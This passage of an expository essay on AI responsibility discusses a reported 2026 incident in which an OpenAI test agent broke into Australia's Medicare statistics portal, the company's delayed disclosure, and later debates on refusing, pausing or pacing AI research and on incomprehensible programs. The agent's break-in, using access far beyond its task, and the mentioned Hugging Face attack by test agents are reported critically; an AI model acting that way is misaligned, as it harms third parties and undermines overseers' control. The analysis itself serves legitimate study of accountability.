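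Her problem is easy to confuse with Matthias's because in both cases a victim looks for someone to blame and finds nobody. With a full account of who knew and decided what, investigators would find people at fault in a problem of many hands, but in a true responsibility gap they would find that everyone had acted reasonably.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The agent had to find out how much the Australian state of Victoria spent on medicines for skin diseases, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

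After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

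| Date in Australia | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. (still 18 June in the United States). |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident during a review of billions of test and training runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there notices. |
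| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have now heard, nine days after the email. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach. |

OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo reported in October that the model had viewed credentials, and the two accounts still conflict. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the breach unacceptable.

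In its first public statement, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". This resembles the blaming of computers that Nissenbaum described, although the word "our" admits some connection. The company went further at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in his place. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said the breach should not have happened and agreed that the company should have gone directly to ministers. He said staff had seen it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also called the breach accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.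 Kwon accepted fault on the company's behalf, but neither report mentions him naming anyone who had made the decisions.

The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review by its own departments. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered, among other things, whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were sufficient. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had already said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties.

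It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent got in without breaking any current law, but HeadTopics is a news aggregator and cites no legal opinion. Albanese avoided the question when a reporter asked. Australia's Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor must prove the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which would be difficult if the breach was an accident. The code allows a court to find the necessary intention in a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but without an investigation, nobody has tested that argument against OpenAI.

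These legal requirements resemble Matthias's conditions of knowledge and control, so the break-in may look like a responsibility gap, because probably no one at OpenAI foresaw that the agent would attack this server. But people there decided to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet, and they could have watched it more closely. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors such runs in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face had made the danger obvious. The review may have established this, but the public cannot find out while the government withholds the findings.

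Responsibility for the delay is easier to assign. For about four weeks, people at OpenAI knew that their agent had broken into a government server, and they could have telephoned any of several ministers. They had all the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for responsibility. Services Australia is responsible for running an outdated portal and not noticing the intruder, but these failures do not excuse OpenAI's silence.

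The Medicare case was therefore mainly a failure to enforce responsibility, and there was no real gap in responsibility for the delay. Part of the failure was that there was little to enforce. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, and Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

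The review also suggested a new offence of failure to prevent harm, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended or foresaw the particular break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that he "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would not cover a company that had taken every reasonable step but whose model broke in anyway. Matthias's argument would still apply only in such a case.

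## Refusing to do the research, and calls to halt it

A researcher who accepts any of these objections can refuse to do the research, keep doing it and try to make it safer, or try to persuade everyone to stop. Norbert Wiener first refused, but soon decided that refusing was not enough.

### Wiener's two refusals

After the Second World War, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited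 power to the people they least trusted with it. He did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener knew his refusal would not stop the project. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and he told the man he could ask for it there. But the request gave him a chance to raise the moral issue with other scientists, who might face the same decision. In *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), James Fenwick, a writer for the American Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but thought it of limited use. He conceded that some of Wiener's critics reasoned more consistently than Wiener did, though their moral standards were lower.

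Two years later, a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic control machinery. He thought it would be technically easy to connect a small, fast, cheap computer to instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, and let it drive the machines. But he expected the resulting factories without employees to cause disastrous unemployment within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace its workers quickly. He refused the job and wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union.

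In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), Wiener admitted that refusing was "manifestly not enough", because other people would soon suggest such an obvious method. He promised to support the union whether it helped to make the machines and kept the profits for labour, or tried to suppress the ideas altogether. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener thought he would probably have to give his ideas to an employer with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none he could trust. Reuther replied that he was interested and the two later met, but the union never went into making automatic machinery.

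Wiener had already argued more generally, in a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), that scientists who suppressed their work would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He did not conclude that he should build automatic factories himself, but advised his colleagues to explain the new field to the public and to work in areas such as physiology and psychology, as far as possible from war and exploitation.

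### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Weizenbaum had less patience with this line of thought. His 1972 article discussed large computer networks and speech recognition, which he feared governments and big companies would use mainly against people. He wrote that to call such systems inevitable "is to surrender one's humanity". In his view, anyone who did so either believed that society had already lost control of its technology or held the "thoroughly immoral position" that someone else would do the work if he didn't. He argued that each computer scientist must decide for himself whether to build the systems, but did not claim that they were necessarily evil.

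He did not explain why the position is immoral, and many conscientious people have held it. Set out in full, the argument from replaceability runs as follows:

1. Someone will do the dangerous work whether or not I do it.
2. If I refuse, somebody else will take my place.
3. What matters morally about my choice is the difference it makes to what happens.
4. My refusal therefore prevents no harm.
5. If my replacement is less careful than I am, my refusal makes things worse.
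6. I may therefore do the work, and if I am unusually careful, I ought to.

When some people refuse to do the work, others sometimes do it instead. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2025 Google also dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

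A common objection is that a person can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened anyway. A hired killer cannot excuse himself by saying that his employer had another killer waiting. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a less extreme example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will work harder at it. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that a theory that simply tells George to take the job leaves this out. Weizenbaum seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that a scientist's fundamental question is "what shall I be?" rather than what he should do.

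Avoiding complicity is a good reason to refuse work that is wrong in itself. If connecting an animal's brain to a computer is an attack on life, as Weizenbaum believed, it is still one when a rival laboratory would do it anyway. But a researcher who objects to AI only because it may cause a disaster has to consider whether refusing makes the disaster more likely, just as George has to consider the people his replacement's weapons would kill.

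Another objection is that researchers who can be replaced individually may not be replaceable as a group. Suppose that 100 people have the skills for a project that needs 60. An employer can replace any one of them, but if 41 refuse, the project stops. If all 100 stay because each thinks he is replaceable, the work goes ahead even though they might all have preferred it to stop. This gives researchers a reason to organise, though it does not show that a lone refusal achieves anything.

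The argument also assumes that joining the work leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. For a company, this is a doubtful assumption, because a new competitor may make the others hurry. A simple example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that whichever company first builds a very powerful system determines whether there is a disaster. Let q be the chance that a careful newcomer gets there first, c the risk of disaster if it does, and r the risk if a rival does:

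total risk = q × c + (1 − q) × r

Suppose the risk is 10% without the newcomer. If the newcomer has a 20% chance of being first and would run a risk of only 5%, its entry lowers the total to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%. But if its rivals respond by cutting back on testing and their risk rises to 12%, the total becomes 10.6%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. The total returns to 10% when the rivals' risk is 11.25%. If the rivals copy the newcomer's precautions instead and their risk falls to 8%, the total is 7.4%. In this example, the newcomer's effect on its rivals can easily matter more than its own carefulness.

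### Companies founded to be more careful

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He added that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men helped found OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI recognised the danger of a race and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI before it did.

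Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could lower it "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He says he wanted Anthropic to set an example that competitors would have to follow, which he calls a race to the top, and not to build safe AI faster than others could build the unsafe kind. For instance, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

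In the numerical example, Amodei is claiming that Anthropic lowers r. He concedes the main objection, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate.

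Nobody has measured either effect. OpenAI has copied some of Anthropic's practices, which supports Amodei's argument. But three attempts to make the race safer each added a competitor. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

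Biologists had shown in the 1970s that scientists can sometimes agree to halt research. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg had already postponed such an experiment himself. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

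The pause lasted about eight months. In February 1975, about 140 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, the precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the precautions into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not occur.

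McCarthy and Weizenbaum had disputed the reasons for this pause. Weizenbaum wanted the biologists to stop out of respect for life itself, and he also attacked the research in a letter to *Science* in July 1976, according to Buchanan's review of Weizenbaum's book (reposted by akito-fujita, 2023). The biologists had a more modest reason, the fear of an infection, which made the pause possible. People who disagreed about the sanctity of life could agree that they did not want an epidemic, and they knew what would allow the work to resume. But because the pause dealt only with the risk of infection, it did not address Weizenbaum's objection.

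The case shows that "someone else will" is not always true, but conditions were unusually favourable to a halt. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and almost none had a commercial rival. The organisers had also asked to halt only particular experiments, not a whole field. Later proposals to halt AI research have had few of these advantages.

### Relinquishment

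Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a far broader proposal in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. He argued that an engineered organism or robot, unlike a nuclear bomb, might copy itself, and that small groups could make one without rare materials or large factories. The only realistic solution he saw was relinquishment, by which he meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

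Joy based this on consequences, not on the view that such machines are wrong in themselves. He wanted more than a delay. His precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty. He wanted similar agreements with inspections, and an oath by which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. He still believed that his own work on reliable software made the world safer, but wrote that he would have to stop if he came to believe the opposite.

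The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered with a version of the replaceability argument. He accepted narrow bans, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but thought that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people adopt technologies, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed out that public opposition had recently checked the spread of genetically modified food, which many had thought unstoppable. This criticism also supports Joy's argument, because it implies that people can refuse a technology. Governments did not take up Joy's proposal, and in 2003 the US Congress authorised a national programme of nanotechnology research.

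Joy's weapons treaty is also an imperfect model for AI. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI research would also have difficulty detecting violations, since the same computers can train a forbidden system or a permitted one.

### A moratorium to prevent suffering

Other proposals to stop AI research concern harm to people. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was worried about harm to the machines. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

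1. Suffering is bad whoever or whatever undergoes it, and people should not needlessly add to the amount in the world.
2. A machine could suffer if it were conscious and had the right kind of inner states.
3. Nobody has an accepted theory of consciousness that would tell engineers when they were about to build such a machine.
4. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale before anyone recognised it.
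5. Researchers should therefore not take the risk until they understand it much better.

Metzinger thought a system must meet four conditions before it can suffer. It must be conscious, it must have a model of itself, and some of its states must feel bad to it. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as its own. Engineers might in principle prevent suffering by building machines that fail to meet one of these conditions. His proposed ban comes close to an objection in principle, because a machine could suffer while doing exactly what its owners intended. But Metzinger gave the ban an end date and said that better knowledge might justify lifting it early or extending it.

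A critic who believes that only living things can be conscious will reject the second step. He has no reason to fear the ban on research that aims at consciousness, since he thinks such research must fail. The words "knowingly risks" are more troublesome because they might cover only a few specialised projects or all work on large language models, depending on which theory of consciousness one accepts. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared existing systems with several scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among those systems, but also no obvious technical barrier to building a system that met the theories' requirements.

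The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley agreed with Metzinger about the danger but proposed a different remedy. They argued that people should build an advanced system only if they can tell from its workings what it experiences, and that they should then watch for signs of suffering and prevent it. This would allow more research than Metzinger's ban, but it depends on knowledge that he thinks nobody has. Butlin and Theodoros Lappas have since argued that organisations should support research on consciousness in machines if its purpose is to prevent their mistreatment. Metzinger published his proposal as a philosophical paper, without collecting signatures, and no government has adopted it.

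### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably. In 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but the companies training them ignored the request.

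More than 800 people signed the statement at first, and more than 100,000 added their names later. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Scientists also probably could not reach a consensus on safety without studying systems close to the kind it would forbid.

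The safety condition makes the prohibition a delay, though possibly a permanent one. The public support condition would keep the ban in force without that support, even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe. A signatory can therefore hold that no company has the right to impose such a change on people who don't want it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since gone further and proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

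### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its own test agents to the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They also described a collective action problem, in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

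The employees wanted the option to slow AI development later, although CNN's headline in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (Gold, 2026) suggests they wanted a slowdown now. This limited request attracted people who would not have signed a call for a ban. Ball, who had joined OpenAI, signed this time. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

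Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including Sutskever's. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. He found Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

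OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Meta declined to comment. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms*. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, thought the wording far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

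Nearly all the signatories stayed in their jobs. If they are right that no company can stop alone, resigning might achieve little, and their positions gave the letter its influence. Wiener had refused the work before he wrote to Reuther, while the signatories asked the government for help and kept doing it. A few people have left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned about the danger.

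### Pacing instead of stopping

Amodei took up the employees' phrase that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators.

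This is a request for delay, and Amodei said explicitly that he did not mean a halt. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument for the DNA pause had the same structure, since the biologists also had a use for the time.

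Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", the blogger Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

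Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve its successors. Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

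Sceptics doubt that much has changed. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the technology blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it released new models in September and November. Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. In early December, the waiting period and the ban on superintelligence were still proposals.

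Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. If he would, his dispute with the people who signed the 2025 statement is mainly about enforcement. If he would not, he is willing to accept the risk for the benefits alone, and he can no longer justify it by saying that someone else would otherwise build AI.

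## Programs that nobody understands

The AI employees who asked in July 2026 for a way to slow down feared that progress would be too fast for people to understand the results. Computer scientists had similar worries by 1960, and many of their early examples were programs that people had written by hand. The people who wrote these programs must have understood each line, but a person can understand every line of a program without understanding the program as a whole.

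Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, gave a short program for finding the square root of a number X. It starts with the guess R = 1 and keeps replacing it with a better one:

new R = (R + X/R) / 2

It stops when R² is within 0.001 of X. For X = 2, the new guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and the last is close enough. A clerk could follow these instructions without knowing why the guesses approach the root, or whether the program will ever stop. To see why, one needs some algebra:

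(new R)² − X = (R² − X)² / (4R²)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so no new guess is below the root. Each step after the first cuts the error, R² − X, to less than a quarter of its previous size. Minsky wrote that until someone has done this kind of analysis, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea". In the revised text of his essay, the program's last line prints the remaining error instead of the root. A clerk would write down −0.000006 as instructed, but anyone who knew what the program was for would see the mistake.

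### What counts as incomprehensible

A system is incomprehensible if nobody can explain or predict its behaviour well enough for the purpose at hand in the time available. The square root program is comprehensible by this definition, because anyone who knows the algebra can explain what it does and check an answer by squaring it, even though few people could predict the answer's sixth decimal place in their heads.

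Weizenbaum's student Rosenberg argued that incomprehensibility depends on who uses a system and what they need from it, and is not a property of the system itself. Her example was an airline reservation system, which may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who try to modify it.

Suppose the airline decides to let passengers hold a seat for a day without paying. A clerk only has to learn which keys to press, but the analyst has to find every part of the program that treats a reserved seat as a paid one, perhaps including the parts that order meals and decide how far to overbook. If nobody can find them all, nobody understands the program for the purpose of changing it, though clerks still understand it for the purpose of booking seats. The claim that nobody understands a program is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the purpose.

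### Understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the widespread belief that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. He also rejected the conclusion that people could therefore always step in and change what it did. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat the man who had written it.

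Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But they can prevent a disaster only if

time to understand + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Machines act faster than people, which leaves less time to correct them. When a machine learns, its designer no longer knows many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions, so people need more time to understand what it is doing. Their criticism of the machine may then have no effect until long after it was needed.

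An off switch is useful only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who does not know this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what its software was doing. A technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. When trading opened, orders meant for the new software set off an old routine on the eighth server. The firm had stopped using this routine in 2003 but never deleted it, and it kept buying and selling shares. Staff could see that something was wrong but did not know what. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old routine there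 as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later explained the failure in detail, so the system could be understood in principle.

Wiener's argument applies only where the machine acts quickly and the damage is hard to undo. People can sometimes gain time without understanding the machine any better. After share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in May 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Such a pause gives up some of the speed people wanted from the machine, and a commander at war may be unwilling to do that. Wiener also warned that a machine may pursue a goal its owners did not really want, a danger that would remain even if it worked slowly.

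### Minsky's patches

Minsky also wanted to refute the belief that computers do only what their programmers tell them, but he thought it was good news that the belief was false, because it meant people could program a computer without first knowing exactly what they wanted.

One of his examples was a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael had written at MIT. When a user typed that one thing "has" another, the program had to determine whether this meant owning it or having it as a part. It searched its stored facts for anything that had the second item as a part and for anyone who owned one. If it found only one of these, it chose that meaning. If it found neither, it prompted the user to rephrase. If it found both, it looked for a closer connection with the first item. The result therefore depended on what users had entered earlier, and Raphael admitted that entering the same sentences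 in a different order could lead to a wrong interpretation.

Minsky compared this part of the program to a court that collects and weighs evidence. A large program contains many such courts, each able to call on others, and the programmer has only a sketchy idea of when they will do so.

Programmers add to the difficulty when they correct a program without studying it. Minsky described a program for the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The first version let the missionaries be eaten. Its author, Warren Teitelman, added a piece of "advice" that made the part that measured progress reject certain moves. A programmer can add such advice without knowing how that part works, but earlier advice may keep the new rule from applying, in which case the program still lets missionaries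 be eaten. The programmer can then study the whole program and fix the underlying fault, or add more advice.

Adding advice is quicker, but when a program grows this way, its programmer soon loses track of how it works. Minsky wrote that the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". Minsky expected this to get worse as several people worked on the same program from different terminals. The program might improve without any of them understanding all of it, or it might get worse and nobody could repair it. He concluded that it makes no sense to say that such a program does only what its programmer told it to do, because "there isn't any one programmer".

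This happens because the parts of a program can interact in so many ways. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 1,000 parts make 499,500, not counting effects that need three or more parts.

Weizenbaum quoted Minsky's passage about patches in the chapter on incomprehensible programs in his 1976 book. He compared writing a large program to setting up a bureaucracy whose offices pass cases between them by routes its founder never planned. The passage was useful to Weizenbaum because Minsky was an enthusiast and a leading builder of such programs. If Minsky said that programmers could only hope their programs would work, Weizenbaum could ask why generals and officials should trust those programs.

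Programmers can make a large program easier to understand by dividing it into modules, as the software engineer David Parnas proposed in 1972. Each module hides its inner workings from the others and connects to them only in a few specified ways. Nobody understands every part of an airliner either, but engineers can divide the work because a change to the seats rarely affects the engines. A group can understand a modular program even if no single member does, as long as later programmers respect the divisions, which they often ignore when patching the program in a hurry.

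### Programs with a theory and programs without one

Weizenbaum's 1972 article had suggested judging whether a large program deserves trust by whether it rests on an explicit theory. Mathlab rested on one, and so did Dendral, the molecule-identifying program that Lederberg and Buchanan worked on. Dendral contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates have. Weizenbaum contrasted these programs with the ones governments and armies relied on, which he called "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". Programmers also added techniques from the theory-based programs to these patchworks, which improved their performance but did not make them easier to understand.

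He thought responsibility had disappeared because people were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. He also thought these rules became immune to change, because anyone who made a large change without understanding the system would probably break it. His example was the operating systems that ran certain large computers. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them, and nobody could change them substantially.

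He feared that each generation would inherit the previous one's systems and only add to them. Because people die, every generation has to learn its culture afresh and leaves some of it behind, but a program that nobody dares to change preserves the decisions of people long gone.

Experience has partly confirmed Weizenbaum's second consequence. In April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's system for paying unemployment benefits, the governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language dating from 1959. But in the late 1990s, programmers around the world had altered a vast number of old programs that stored years as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Many of the original programmers had left, and the work was expensive but caused no disaster. Programmers can therefore change a system they do not fully understand if they know exactly what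 to look for. Weizenbaum's claim holds better for changes to a system's basic design.

Weizenbaum credited Wiener with foreseeing all this, but they described different dangers. The checkers program Wiener discussed had one author and used a known method, and it surpassed its author because it learned. The patchwork programs Weizenbaum described need not learn or act quickly. A ministry could spend a year examining one and still not find out why it refuses certain applications. Slowing the machine down would help with Wiener's problem but not with Weizenbaum's.

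Having a theory also helps less than Weizenbaum implied. It helps people check a program's results but does little to make the program easier to change. Rosenberg discussed Macsyma, a large MIT program for mathematics. Its users can catch a wrong answer by consulting the mathematics, and most of them never need to know how the program works. But someone also has to establish that the program carries out the theory correctly, and she warned that the code may remain largely incomprehensible to anyone who has to modify it. Even the square root program can fail to carry out its theory. The algebra proves that it stops, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so for some very large values of X the program may never get within 0.001 and will run forever.

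For many tasks, programmers had no theory to build on. Benjamin Kuipers wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* that they were exceedingly unlikely to solve the problems of intelligence without a deep theory, so he did not expect intelligent machines that nobody understood. Joshua Lederberg, however, thought that for some complex problems people would have to start a program and let it grow, because they could not write it out in detail. They might then gain substantial power to solve problems without necessarily understanding them. Trained networks have borne out Lederberg's forecast. They now do much of what Kuipers thought would need a deep theory, and researchers are still trying to work out how.

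### How systems become incomprehensible

Rosenberg blamed the way organisations produce software more than she blamed the machines. Companies reward getting a system running by the deadline, and treat careful design, testing and documentation as luxuries. Programmers work on small tasks without knowing how they fit together, and many move to another project once the system runs, before the problems appear. Finding a fault is interesting, but reorganising the program to stop it recurring is tedious and expensive, so programmers patch it instead.

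She did not think complexity made this inevitable, since Macsyma was huge and its users could still understand it. She also rejected the claim that modern life is so complex that it needs computers. She quoted a defender of military systems analysis who admitted that growing computing power had encouraged more complex analyses.

Some systems are incomprehensible because nobody understood the work before a computer took it over. When the Bank of America computerised its operations in the late 1960s, the designers discovered that no complete set of rules governed banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions case by case. The designers had to write the missing rules, which discouraged staff from making allowances for individual customers. Nobody had intended this change, and even a perfectly readable program would not have prevented it.

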